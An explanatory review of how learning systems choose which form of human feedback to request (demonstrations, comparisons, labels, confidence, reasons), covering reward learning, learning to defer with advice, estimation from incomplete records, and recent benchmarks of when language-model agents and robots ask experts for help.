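In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that the best form of feedback depends on how reliable the person is (β). They simulated people who gave demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops on grids of coloured squares. Demonstrations provided the most information when people were reliable, but comparisons provided more than demonstrations when people were unreliable, even with the same β for both forms.

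Suppose a robot can take any of 20 routes and considers four reward functions equally likely. Each reward function gives 1 to a different favourite route and 0 to the other 19. The robot can ask the person either to demonstrate a route or to compare two of the four favourites.

| β | Chance of demonstrating the favourite | Chance of picking the favourite in a comparison that includes it | Bits from a demonstration | Bits from a comparison |
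|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 28% | 88% | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 89% | 99% | 1.65 | 0.47 |

An unreliable demonstrator can take any of 19 wrong routes, 16 of which provide no information about which reward function is right. The comparison removes those 16 routes from the options. But it provides at most half a bit of information, because two of the four reward functions make the person indifferent between the routes being compared. Which form of question is more informative therefore depends on the number of reward functions as well as β. In the coffee example, which has only two candidate reward functions, the best comparison provides more information than a demonstration at every level of reliability above zero.

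A robot that misjudges β can misread a person's answers. Suppose it considers two reward functions equally likely, one that prefers route A by 1 and another that prefers route B by 1. A person with a β of 1 picks the wrong route 27% of the time. If the robot assumes a β of 5, it treats each answer as 148 times as likely under the reward function that prefers the chosen route, so a single mistake makes it 99% sure of the wrong reward function.

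Underestimating β does less harm than overestimating it. If the person's β is 5 and the robot assumes 1, a correct answer raises its confidence to only 73%. It needs five correct answers to reach the confidence that one should have given it, but the person's answers are rarely wrong. Ghosal and colleagues prove that if people never make mistakes, the true reward function fits their answers at least as well as any other, whatever β the robot assumes. When a person does make a mistake, the probability that the robot assigns to that answer under the true reward function falls exponentially as its assumed β rises, so the paper recommends an estimate that is too low over one that is too high.

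A low estimate can still lead the robot to choose the wrong form. In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, but the robot assumed 1 for all three. Correcting the values used to choose the questions was particularly important, because the robot otherwise underestimated how good the comparisons were. In a second simulation, where the robot overestimated β for every form, correcting the values used to interpret the answers mattered more.

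To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues first tell people what reward function to pursue. In the simulations, each person gave five answers for each of four known reward functions. The robot then chose the β that made those answers most probable. For comparisons in which one option is always better by 1, the best estimate is

β = ln(share right / share wrong).

Someone who gets 15 of 20 comparisons right has an estimated β of about 1.1. If they get all 20 right, the estimate is infinite, so a designer should cap it, especially since overestimates do more harm than underestimates.

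A user study tested the procedure with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers estimated β from four of the functions and tested the robot on the fifth. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot chose between the two forms. The researchers had deliberately made demonstrating hard by using controls that sometimes slipped, so the study shows that a difference in reliability can matter but not how large such differences usually are.

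Calibration takes up some of the time it is meant to save, and people may make different mistakes when they pursue their own goals than they do during calibration. Ghosal and colleagues also ignored how long each form of question takes to answer. Differences in answering time can make comparisons the better choice even for a reliable person.

### Instructions in words

Language is hard to fit into this framework, because a robot can't list every sentence a person might say. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) trained a model to represent robot movements and short instructions in the same mathematical space. Adding the representation of "move farther from the stove" to that of a movement gives an imagined movement that stays farther from the stove.

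Each instruction then counts as a comparison in which the person preferred the imagined movement to the original. Because the person chose to mention the stove instead of, say, the robot's speed, the method also assumes that they would prefer the imagined movement to those that other instructions would have produced. One sentence can therefore yield many comparisons, whereas a choice between two movements yields one.

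Ten people taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each gave 20 instructions and made 20 comparisons. Half started with instructions and half with comparisons. Every five questions, they rated the movement that the robot had learned to rank highest. These ratings were significantly higher overall with instructions. People also scored the experience of giving instructions 23.9% higher on average in a survey, and took 11.3% less time per question, including typing, because they had to watch only one movement.

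| Rated as satisfactory | Instructions | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 people | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The robot picked the movements to compare at random, so many pairs may have differed in ways that taught it little, and better-chosen pairs might have narrowed the gap. The instructions also relied on a model trained earlier on several hundred movements and sentences about the same kitchen. The model could interpret only references to objects in that training data, so speaking freely might have been of little use to someone who mentioned a new object.

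### Six forms for the same tasks

The simulations so far used small grids or reward functions with a few weights. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tested larger neural networks on ten tasks, including simulated walking, moving an object with a robot arm and driving. The researchers generated six forms of feedback from the true rewards and from agents that already performed well:

- ratings from 1 to 10
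- comparisons
- demonstrations
- corrections
- scores for groups of similar situations and actions
- comparisons between such groups.

In one study, researchers trained a separate reward model on 10,000 pieces of each form of feedback, then trained a new agent to maximise that model's predictions. Scores for groups and comparisons between groups generally gave the best results, but demonstrations were best for a simulated swimmer. Ordinary comparisons had no general advantage, although developers use them more than any other form.

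The researchers also added errors to the feedback. These errors weakened the match with the true reward more for ratings and comparisons than for group scores. A moderate amount of error sometimes improved the final agent, particularly with corrections. The researchers suggest that the errors kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences between similar movements.

These results don't show that designers should ask people to score groups of situations. The simulation calculated each score by averaging the true rewards in the group, which a person would find hard to do. It also used the same number of answers for every form of question, although 10,000 demonstrations would take a person far longer than 10,000 ratings.

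Averaging the reward models from all six forms matched the best single form for a simulated running animal, but did no better than the single forms did on average for a two-legged walker, so combining the forms was not a safe way to avoid choosing between them.

### When the model of the person is wrong

An estimate of expected information gain is only as accurate as the system's predictions of how people answer. A single reliability parameter, β, can't describe every kind of mistake. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, who focused on the most intense moment of a movement, or who were too optimistic about good outcomes. Fitting β helped with the first two biases but not with optimism, because no value of β reproduced the optimists' behaviour well.

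Regret is 0 when the robot does as well as it would with the true reward function and 1 when it does no better than acting at random. For people who were both short-sighted and focused on intense moments, fitting β reduced regret from 0.37 to 0.11, and an exact model of the biases reduced it to 0.05. A fitted β can therefore be useful even when the formula is wrong. But if a bias always skews answers in the same direction, more answers can make the robot more confident in the same mistake.

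People may also not answer. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) accounts for this in a method for robots that learn to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase. When choosing a form, the robot considers its cost, the probability that the person will respond, and how much it has learned from that form so far. It also gives a bonus to forms it has rarely tried. But the method needs the costs and probabilities in advance and assumes that every answer is accurate.

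The robot's fixed interpretation of feedback can also distort a person's answer. If a person disapproves of an action without saying how bad it is, the robot treats the side effect as severe. A vase that breaks on a carpet then counts as much as one that breaks on a hard floor, even if the person considers the first minor. A richer form of feedback, in which the person also states the severity, avoids this.

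### Information that changes nothing

An answer may tell a robot something that doesn't affect what it does. Suppose the coffee robot is 90% sure that its owner cares about the rug and thinks there is a 50% chance that the owner wants it to keep away from pianos, but it will work only in a room with a rug and no piano. If the owner answers perfectly, a question about pianos provides 1 bit and a question about the rug provides 0.47 bits, but only the answer about the rug can change the robot's route.

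A system can measure this by calculating how much an answer is expected to improve its best decision:

value of asking = E[best expected reward after the answer] − best expected reward now.

If the robot goes well clear of the rug, its expected reward is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A perfect answer about the rug would let it always take the right route and get a reward of 3, so the question is worth the difference, 0.3. The question about pianos is worth nothing. Learning to Ask ranks cases on the same principle.

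*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* also found only a weak relationship between how closely a learned reward function matched the true one and how well the resulting agent performed. On a simulated humanoid, some agents did nearly as well as the experts although their reward functions matched the true one poorly. On a four-legged robot, the match was close but the agents did worse than expected. Accuracy on a fixed set of movements therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward function will lead the agent towards better behaviour.

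Choosing questions only for the information they provide can also discourage the person answering them. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) describes robots that learn from people's rankings of movements. Even when such a robot has nearly learned what a person wants, the questions with the highest information gain still show movements it is uncertain about, which may not be good ones. The person sees no progress, although the robot's estimate of their preferences is improving, and may reasonably give up.

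Calculating the value of asking is harder than calculating information gain, because the system has to work out its best decision after every possible answer. It also has to know which decisions it will face. A hospital diagnosing one patient knows this, so it should choose the form of question by its effect on the diagnosis. A household robot has more reason to learn about pianos now if it may later work in rooms with them, and for such a robot information gain is a sensible substitute for the value of asking.

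## How can a system learn which form to request for each case?

A system that can estimate the value of a question in advance can also choose which form of feedback to request for each case, a problem that Pugnana and colleagues left open. It chooses the option with the lowest expected loss plus cost, counting "no question" as one of the options. Learning to Ask applies this rule with only one form of feedback. The rule is simple, but estimating the losses is harder because the system usually has little data on what the forms it didn't request would have achieved.

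### Three cases, four options

The table uses invented figures. The first number in each cell is the expected loss, here the chance of a wrong decision, and the second adds the cost of the question. The costs are 0 for no question, 0.02 for a label, 0.04 for a label with a confidence rating, and 0.15 for reasons. A cost of 0.02 means the designers would ask up to 50 such questions to prevent one wrong decision.

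| Case | No question | Label | Confidence | Reasons | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.12 → 0.16 | 0.10 → 0.25 | Confidence, 0.16 |
| B | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.30 → 0.32 | 0.28 → 0.32 | 0.08 → 0.23 | Reasons, 0.23 |
| C | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.03 → 0.18 | No question, 0.05 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

Case B might be an X-ray that makes sense only if the doctor mentions recent surgery, so a label helps little even with a confidence rating. In case C, the model is already so accurate that no answer is worth requesting.

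Choosing separately for each case gives a total of 0.44, compared with 0.56 for confidence, the best single form. A quarter of this reduction comes from not asking about case C, since a system that could ask only for confidence but could skip cases would reach 0.53. The other three quarters come from choosing the form.

The price of the doctor's time affects what the system should ask for as well as how often it should ask. If every cost doubled, reasons for case B would come to 0.38 and a label to 0.34, so the system should switch to a label. The best options for cases A and C would stay the same.

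### Choosing an expert and a source together

The closest formal result is learning to defer with advice, a framework Montreuil and colleagues first posted in March 2026. The system must choose an expert and a source of information together, before seeing what the source contains.

They give the example of a bank that screens transactions for fraud with two models. The bank can buy the account's recent history, buy a report on the customer's device, or buy nothing, which makes six combinations. For a transaction *x*, the best combination of expert *j* and source *k* is the one that minimises

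E[ℓ<sub>*j*,*k*</sub> | *x*] + β<sub>*j*</sub> + γ<sub>*k*</sub>,

where ℓ<sub>*j*,*k*</sub> is the loss if expert *j* decides with source *k*, β<sub>*j*</sub> is the expert's fee and γ<sub>*k*</sub> is the source's fee. This is equivalent to finding the best source for each expert and then comparing the experts at their best. An expert who does worse unaided can therefore win. But a source that improves an expert who still loses the comparison is worth nothing.

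In this framework the advice goes to the expert, and every expert in the paper's experiments is a model. Using the framework to choose between forms of human answer is an extension that the paper doesn't test. The model that makes the final decision would replace the expert, and the doctor's label, confidence or reasons would replace the source. The formula would still hold, because it requires only an expected loss and a cost for each option. But a doctor's answer, unlike the report a bank requests on a device, can depend on the wording of the question and on how many questions came before.

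### Why multiplying two losses fails

A designer might train one component to choose the expert and another to choose the source, then multiply their losses to train both together. Montreuil and colleagues show that this can lead to the wrong choice even with unlimited data. Suppose the total costs are:

| | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Expert 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

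The best choice is expert 1 without the source, at a cost of 0.10. But ordinary training methods need smooth functions, so the designer replaces each yes-or-no choice with a score *t* that can take any value. With exponential losses, the component that chooses the source for an expert with costs *u* and *v* minimises

*u* e<sup>−*t*</sup> + *v* e<sup>*t*</sup>.

The minimum of this is 2√(*uv*), which is 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.40 for expert 2. The system therefore picks expert 2 and incurs 0.20, twice as much as necessary. The 0.90 raises expert 1's minimum even though the system would never obtain the source for that expert. Logistic losses, another common choice, can fail in the same way.

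The same thing could happen with forms of answer. Suppose the first row stands for asking the doctor, with a loss of 0.10 for a good form and 0.90 for a poor one, and the second row stands for not asking, where the loss is 0.20 whichever form the system would have used. Multiplying the losses would then lead the system not to ask, so adding a poor form to the options could stop it from using a good one.

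A system can treat each combination as a single option and score it separately. This leads to the right choice given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, but it can be wasteful when data is limited. Montreuil and colleagues propose an alternative.

### Using an outcome that costs nothing

Reference conditional classification starts from an expert who decides without any advice. Once the true label is known, checking whether this reference expert was right requires no further information. For every other combination of expert and advice, the method learns two error rates, one for cases where the reference expert is right and one for cases where the reference expert is wrong.

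Suppose the reference is wrong on 20% of cases like the current one. Another combination is wrong 10% of the time when the reference is right, and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Its overall error rate is

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20.

When a new case arrives, the system doesn't know whether the reference would be right, so it uses the average error rate it has learned for each combination. It adds the fees and picks the combination with the lowest total. The system learns the error rates without using the fees, so in principle a designer could change a fee without retraining.

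Montreuil and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In FEVER, three language models judged whether a claim was supported, refuted or impossible to settle, and the system could request passages found by four kinds of search, for a fee. In Sensitive, three simpler models looked for fraudulent transactions, and the system could request up to four increasingly detailed sets of facts about each transaction, also for a fee. The table shows the average loss, including fees, at the paper's main fee level for each task.

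| Method | FEVER | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an expert, no sources | 0.627 | 0.273 |
| Score every combination | 0.584 | 0.258 |
| Reference conditional classification | 0.576 | 0.253 |

The new method had the lowest average loss at all eight fee levels on FEVER and all nine on Sensitive. However, most of the improvement came from being able to buy information at all. The experiments didn't include a system that always used the same expert and source, so they don't measure what choosing case by case adds, which in the invented table is the difference between 0.56 and 0.44. The researchers used the evaluation data to decide which version of each trained model to keep, so all the losses are probably a little too low.

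The system did respond sensibly to higher fees. On Sensitive, it bought information for 36% of transactions at one fee level, 8% at five times that level, and almost none at ten times that level.

### Records that hold only one form of answer

To apply the rule to people, a system needs to know how well each form works on each kind of case, and few datasets contain this information. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* notes that even one expert label per case can be too expensive for a large dataset, and each extra form adds to the work. A project can't simply ask the same doctor for a label and later for reasons, because the doctor may remember the image. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of answers to patients' medical questions, each annotator judged half of their assigned answers in a coarse form and half in a detailed form.

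Past records can also be misleading. Suppose doctors wrote reasons mostly for difficult X-rays, and a model using those reasons was wrong on 15% of those X-rays, while a model using only labels was wrong on 10% of easy ones. Reasons would look worse than labels, even though the error rate on the difficult X-rays might have been 30% without them.

Active feature acquisition is a similar problem, in which a system chooses which measurements to take for each case. *Learning-To-Measure* (2025) sets out conditions under which a system can learn from incomplete records. One is that the recorded features must explain any systematic difference between the cases that have a measurement and those that don't. Another is that every option must have had some chance of being used on every kind of case. A hospital that has never asked for reasons about children's X-rays, for example, can't learn from its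 records how much those reasons would help.

Random assignment satisfies both conditions. For each training case, the system draws a form at random with known probabilities, asks for it, and later compares its own decision with the true diagnosis. It can draw promising forms more often. The probabilities can depend on the image and on earlier results, but not on the current case's answer or diagnosis.

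The system can then estimate the loss for each form by inverse-probability weighting. If it draws form *k* with probability ρ, the estimate from *n* cases is

(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*I*<sub>*i*</sub> / ρ) ℓ<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *I*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if case *i* received form *k* and 0 if it didn't, and ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is the loss on that case. With four equally likely forms, each observed loss counts four times, to make up for the three cases in four that received another form.

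The estimate is right on average, but it varies more. Suppose a form leads to a wrong decision on 20% of cases. Out of 100 cases, about 25 receive that form and about 5 of those lead to wrong decisions, so the estimate is 5 × 4 / 100 = 20%. If 30 cases happen to receive it and 6 lead to wrong decisions, the estimate rises to 24%, although 6 out of 30 is still 20%.

If the form were requested on every case, the variance per case would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. With weighting, a case contributes 4 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise, so the variance is 16 × 0.05 − 0.2² = 0.76. The table compares the weighted estimate with two better ones. The last row uses the error rates from the example above, where the reference is wrong on 20% of cases, and its variance is an approximation for large samples.

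| Estimate | Variance per case | Cases needed to match 100 complete records | Typical error with 400 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form used on every case | 0.16 | 100 | 2.0 points |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.76 | 475 | 4.4 points |
| Average over only the cases that received the form | 0.64 | 400 | 4.0 points |
| Reference conditional classification | 0.52 | 325 | 3.6 points |

In case A of the invented table, confidence beats a label by only 0.04, so even 400 similar cases might not be enough to show which is better. The comparison is even harder for forms the system rarely requests. If it asks for reasons on only 5% of cases because they are expensive, weighting makes the variance about 25 times as large as with complete records.

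The reference helps because the system learns the reference's error rate from every case, including those that received other forms. In a simulation by Montreuil and colleagues, using the reference cut the variance by 47.5% compared with averaging over only the relevant cases. It made no difference when the reference's success did not help predict the other combination's. For forms of human answer, the obvious reference is the model's own decision without help. This would be useful if the model, when given the doctor's answer, still tends to get wrong the images it gets wrong alone.

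### Many thin records or a few complete ones?

A project with a fixed number of questions can ask for every form on a few cases or for one form on many. Montreuil and colleagues compared the two approaches. On Sensitive, requesting one source for each of 8,000 transactions gave a loss of 0.256, while requesting all four for each of 2,000 transactions gave 0.263. On FEVER, with 11,248 requests, the losses were 0.601 and 0.627. Spreading requests over more cases gave a lower average loss at every budget except the largest on Sensitive, where both approaches requested everything and did equally well.

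Hospitals might gain less from this. The comparison counted only purchases of information, not the true labels, and the approach with thin records used four times as many labels. If each true diagnosis required a biopsy or a panel of specialists, labels could cost more than the questions. The researchers also used complete records for 3,750 FEVER claims to select and evaluate the trained models. Those records required 15,000 purchases outside the budget, more than the training budget in the comparison above.

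Another approach is to predict the missing answers. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) uses a few examples of an expert's work to predict how that expert would label other cases. On three datasets, deferral systems trained on the predicted labels soon came close to those trained with full information. This works for deferral because the system mainly needs to know when the expert is likely to be right. It works less well for judging what an answer adds, since predicted reasons would leave out facts such as last month's surgery and so make real reasons look less useful than they are.

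### When the form changes the answer

A doctor asked for a label and a confidence rating might give a different label than if asked for the label alone. This makes it risky to reuse the first answer as the answer to a label-only request, although doing so would be convenient.

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five ways of labelling tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. In each group, three people labelled each of the same 3,000 tweets. All groups used the same definitions, and only the layout differed, such as whether both questions appeared on one screen and which came first.

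People marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech when they judged hate speech and offensive language on one screen, and 33.5% when they went through all their tweets for hate speech first and then again for offensive language. The share marked as offensive ranged from 51.6% to 59.0% across the five layouts. The layout also affected the models trained on the answers. On a test set that combined all five layouts, balanced accuracy for offensive language, which gives both classes equal weight, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2%.

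Asking for reasons instead of just labels is a much bigger change than altering the screen, so a system should probably treat a label given with reasons as a different measurement from a label given alone. Hate speech is partly a matter of opinion, and survey research cited by Kern and colleagues finds that wording affects answers to questions of opinion more than answers to questions of fact, so the effect on diagnoses may be smaller. Language models used as annotators have a similar problem. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) reports that asking them for confidence changes the measurement that the confidence is supposed to check, and that the same design change can affect different models in opposite ways.

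This experiment's design is a good template for comparing forms. Randomly assigning people, rather than cases, to forms gives every case an answer in every form without asking anyone about the same case twice. It requires five times as many answers as a single layout. It also keeps each person on one form. A system that chooses a form for each case would make people switch between forms, which might slow them down or change their answers.

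### A system that learned a mixture instead

In *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, Kreutzer and Riezler (2019) trained a neural network to choose the form of feedback for a German-to-English translation model. For each sentence, this "regulator" could request a full correction, ask a person to mark the correct parts, or let the model train on its own output. One version could also skip the sentence. The regulator's reward was the improvement in translation quality divided by the sum of the human effort and a small constant. Effort was the number of characters typed or words clicked. The researchers simulated the human feedback from existing translations.

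The regulated systems gained 0.4 to 0.5 points on BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations, with as little as one twenty-third of the effort of correcting everything. Correcting everything eventually gave better translations, because the regulator tended to select feedback that helped immediately, which limited long-term improvement.

But the regulator doesn't seem to have learned which form to request for each sentence. It behaved much like a rule that ignores the sentence, uses the form with the best average record 75% of the time, and picks another at random otherwise. The researchers measured improvement only after each batch of 32 sentences, so the regulator got no information about which choices in a batch had helped.

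In the invented table, a system that learned only each form's average value would ask for confidence in every case and get 0.56. Showing that a system chooses well case by case therefore requires comparing it with the best fixed form and the best fixed mixture, as well as with the most demanding form.

### When one question leads to another

So far the system has asked at most one question per case. If it can ask a second, the best first question may change.

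Take case B, and suppose the doctor is sure half the time. The expected loss is 0.06 after a sure answer and 0.50 after an unsure one, which averages 0.28, as in the table. Suppose also that reasons would reduce the 0.50 to 0.10 but wouldn't improve on a sure answer. Asking for reasons immediately costs 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23. Asking for confidence first, and for reasons only if the doctor is unsure, costs

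0.04 + ½ × 0.06 + ½ × (0.15 + 0.10) = 0.195.

A system that evaluates each question as if it were the last would not find this plan. It would value confidence at 0.32 and reasons at 0.23, so it would ask for reasons first.

Sometimes two questions are useful only together. Suppose an X-ray has lost its left-or-right marker, and a surgeon needs to know which lung has collapsed. The system could ask which side of the picture shows the trapped air, or whether the picture is mirrored. If the two possible answers to each question are equally likely, either answer alone leaves a 50% chance of choosing the wrong lung, but both together identify the collapsed one.

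*A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying* (Ijju, 2023) models a series of questions as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard framework for making a sequence of decisions with incomplete information. The state consists of the data collected so far and the current estimate of what the person wants. Each question is an action, the person's answer is an observation, and the system then moves to a new state. A demonstration changes the state by adding an example to the data, a correction replaces an example, and a comparison only updates the estimate.

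For a single case, the same approach gives the lowest expected total cost, *V*, from what the system currently knows, *b*:

*V*(*b*) = min { *L*(*b*), min<sub>*q*</sub> [*c*<sub>*q*</sub> + E *V*(*b*′)] }.

*L*(*b*) is the expected loss from deciding now, *c*<sub>*q*</sub> is the penalty for asking question *q*, and *b*′ is the information the system will have after the answer. Choosing one question at a time replaces *V*(*b*′) with *L*(*b*′) and so ignores any later question. If each question about the mirrored X-ray carries a penalty of 0.04, a system using the one-step rule asks nothing and has an expected loss of 0.50, while a system using the full calculation asks both questions, for a total penalty of 0.08.

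Ijju's paper presents a way of organising methods and has no experiments. It notes that few methods make explicit how much a question is worth to the learning process as a whole, which is information a planner would need.

Looking one step ahead is enough for some tasks. Konyushkova, Uijlings and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Intelligent Dialogs for Bounding Box Annotation*, studied how to get a box drawn around an object in a photograph. The system can propose a box and ask whether it fits, or ask the person to draw one. If checking takes *t*<sub>V</sub> seconds, drawing takes *t*<sub>D</sub> seconds and the person will accept the proposed box with probability *p*, checking first takes *t*<sub>V</sub> + (1 − *p*)*t*<sub>D</sub> seconds on average. That is faster than drawing immediately when

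*p* > *t*<sub>V</sub> / *t*<sub>D</sub>.

The paper cites a drawing method that takes 7 seconds per box. If a check took 2 seconds, the system should propose any box with more than a 29% chance of acceptance. With three candidates at 50%, 30% and 20%, it should propose the first two and then ask for a drawing, which takes 5.45 seconds on average. Proposing the third too would raise the average to 5.66 seconds. With an older method that takes 25.5 seconds per box, the threshold falls to 8%, and all three are worth proposing.

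Konyushkova and colleagues prove that this rule gives the shortest expected time if the probabilities are correct and the answers are independent. Independence means that rejecting one box doesn't change the chance that the next one fits, so planning further ahead doesn't help. But in the X-ray examples, one answer changes the value of the next question. Konyushkova and colleagues' system was faster than always drawing or always checking first, and in most tests it also beat every fixed combination of the two. The best balance between checking and drawing shifted as the model that proposed the boxes improved.

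Planning across cases is harder because each answer changes the model used for later cases. In simulations by Anand and Saisubramanian, a robot that had to push a box learned faster when it compared its actions with a person's demonstrations before asking for corrections, while a robot that had to avoid breaking vases did better with the opposite order. Because fatigue may also make people less reliable, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests adjusting the form of feedback during a session.

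Requesting forms in sequence also makes the data problem worse. To learn what a person's reasons add after an unsure answer, a system needs cases that have both answers. If each case is randomly assigned only one form, no case has both. One weighting method in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings* (2023) keeps only the cases with every measurement. Five forms allow 20 ordered pairs and 60 ordered triples, so each sequence would appear in very few records.

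A designer can avoid most of this by allowing only one or two plans, such as asking for a label and a confidence estimate, then asking for reasons if the doctor is unsure. The system would then need to randomise only whether it asks the second question. If it asked that question after a random half of the unsure answers, each observed loss would have a weight of 2, instead of the 20 needed when choosing at random among 20 ordered pairs.

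## Do AI agents and robots now ask experts the right things?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, for example by searching files, running code and sending messages. If it can consult someone, it has to decide when to ask and what to ask. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that makes these decisions separately. It asks only if it expects to learn enough about a person's goal to justify interrupting them, and then it picks the most informative question. Researchers have since tested how language models make these decisions without such a rule.

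### Help that can only lose points

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. For each question, a model could choose an answer or consult an expert. A right answer earned 1 point, whether it came from the model or the expert, and a wrong one earned nothing. Consulting carried a points penalty. The prompt stated the penalty and the expert's accuracy. As in learning to defer, a model should consult only when the expert's accuracy, minus the penalty, exceeds its own chance of being right.

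The highest waiting cost was 1.5 points. A model that consulted at that price could score at most −0.5, while a model that answered alone scored at least 0, so consulting was a mistake however unsure the model was. All seven still did it, on 21% to 94% of trials. They also barely reacted to the numbers in the prompt:

| Change in the prompt | Effect on asking if models followed the rule | Observed effect |
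|---|---|---|
| Waiting cost rises from 0 to 0.1 | Down 10 to 16 points | From 1 point down to 14 points up |
| Free expert's accuracy rises from 60% to 95% | Up 42 to 72 points | From 4 points down to 6 points up |

The models did ask more often when they were less sure of their own answers, but they had difficulty combining that uncertainty with the other information. All seven could almost always identify the larger of two numbers. Yet when You and colleagues gave them only accuracies and costs, with no question to answer, they chose the better action on 59% to 69% of trials. Giving them the expected score of each action raised this to between 83% and almost 100%. But when three of the models received these scores alongside real science questions, their own answers became less accurate.

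These models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers had switched off their reasoning modes. A broader test covered 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. At the highest cost, 16 of them clearly consulted on more than half of the questions, and 18 showed no clear sign of consulting on more than 5%.

A simple remedy is to have a program apply the rule instead of leaving the decision to the model. You and colleagues tested this on stored answers from eight models and from a larger model that served as the expert. The program earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. A version that used only each model's average accuracy did at least as well as one that used its confidence on each question. The gain therefore came from taking the costs into account, and choosing question by question added nothing. The rule also adjusts when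 costs change, whereas an agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold needs someone to tune that threshold by hand for each task and cost, as *Value of Information* (2026) points out.

### A robot that has dropped something

In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) tested six open models that can interpret images. Each model decided how a simulated robot arm should respond to its failures. When an object slips out of the gripper, for instance, the grip may have been too weak, the object too heavy or its surface too slippery, and each cause needs a different repair. The model could act on its own diagnosis or first ask a human one question.

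The researchers measured costs in retries. A right repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 11 in total, and a question costs 3. The simulated human names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a vague reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If the model's own diagnosis is right with probability *p*, and the model falls back on it after a vague reply, the expected costs are

acting: 11 − 10*p*

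asking: 6 − 1.5*p*.

Asking is better when *p* is below 0.59. If the penalty for a question is only 1, the threshold rises to 0.82, and if the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

With only camera images, none of the models diagnosed failures better than a rule that always names the most common cause. After asking the human one question, the four models with usable data reached an accuracy of 70% to 81%. That is roughly the human's 80% reliability, so the models did little more than pass on the answer.

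None of the models adjusted sensibly as the penalty for asking a question rose from 1 to 10. A model that is right about 32% of the time should stop asking once the penalty reaches about 5.3. Three models asked almost every time at every penalty level. Llama asked on only 19% to 29% of failures, even when the penalty was low, and InternVL3's rate drifted from 97% to 77%. Cosmos-Reason2's rate varied from 11% to 89% with the wording of the prompt, but the penalty had no such effect.

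Sometimes the robot could use a sensor at a lower cost than asking a person. A simple classifier could identify the cause of a slipped grasp 99% of the time from the forces at the robot's wrist, while no image classifier got above 55%. When Pathak and Krishna wrote the force readings out as ten lines of text, four of the six models did better than always guessing the most common cause. One of the other two, Qwen, reached 51% when it also had the images. If reading the sensor costs 0.5, Qwen's expected cost is 6.4 with the sensor and 7.8 without help. Asking a person has an expected cost of 5.5 if a question costs 3, so Qwen should ask. If a question costs 6, the expected cost of asking rises to 8.5, and Qwen should read the sensor instead.

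### Coding agents that don't ask enough

Unlike the quiz-taking models, which asked too often, coding agents ask too rarely. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) used 300 database and software tasks. In each task, people had removed, made vague or contradicted three to five pieces of information. An agent could ask for the missing pieces at any time. A language model compared each question with the list of gaps and returned the stored answer if the question matched one.

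| Model | Database tasks, all information given | Database tasks, agent must ask | Software tasks, all information given | Software tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

The figures show how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. A task fails if a single gap remains, so an agent with an 80% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 41% of the time. But in the database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps, and Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61%.

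The difference from the quiz probably comes from how the option to ask appears. The quiz always listed "consult the expert" alongside the four answers. A coding agent has to notice that something is missing, often halfway through the work, and it can carry on with a plausible guess instead of asking. Training can help. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward that combined the share of gaps it asked about with the share of its questions that addressed a gap. The model then asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between database and software work.

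### Several agents, one person

The right time for an agent to ask also depends on whether other agents are waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that send questions to the same person. Each agent lacks one fact. In each period, it can search old records for the fact or do work that doesn't need it, and it can have a question waiting for the person while it does either. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per period.

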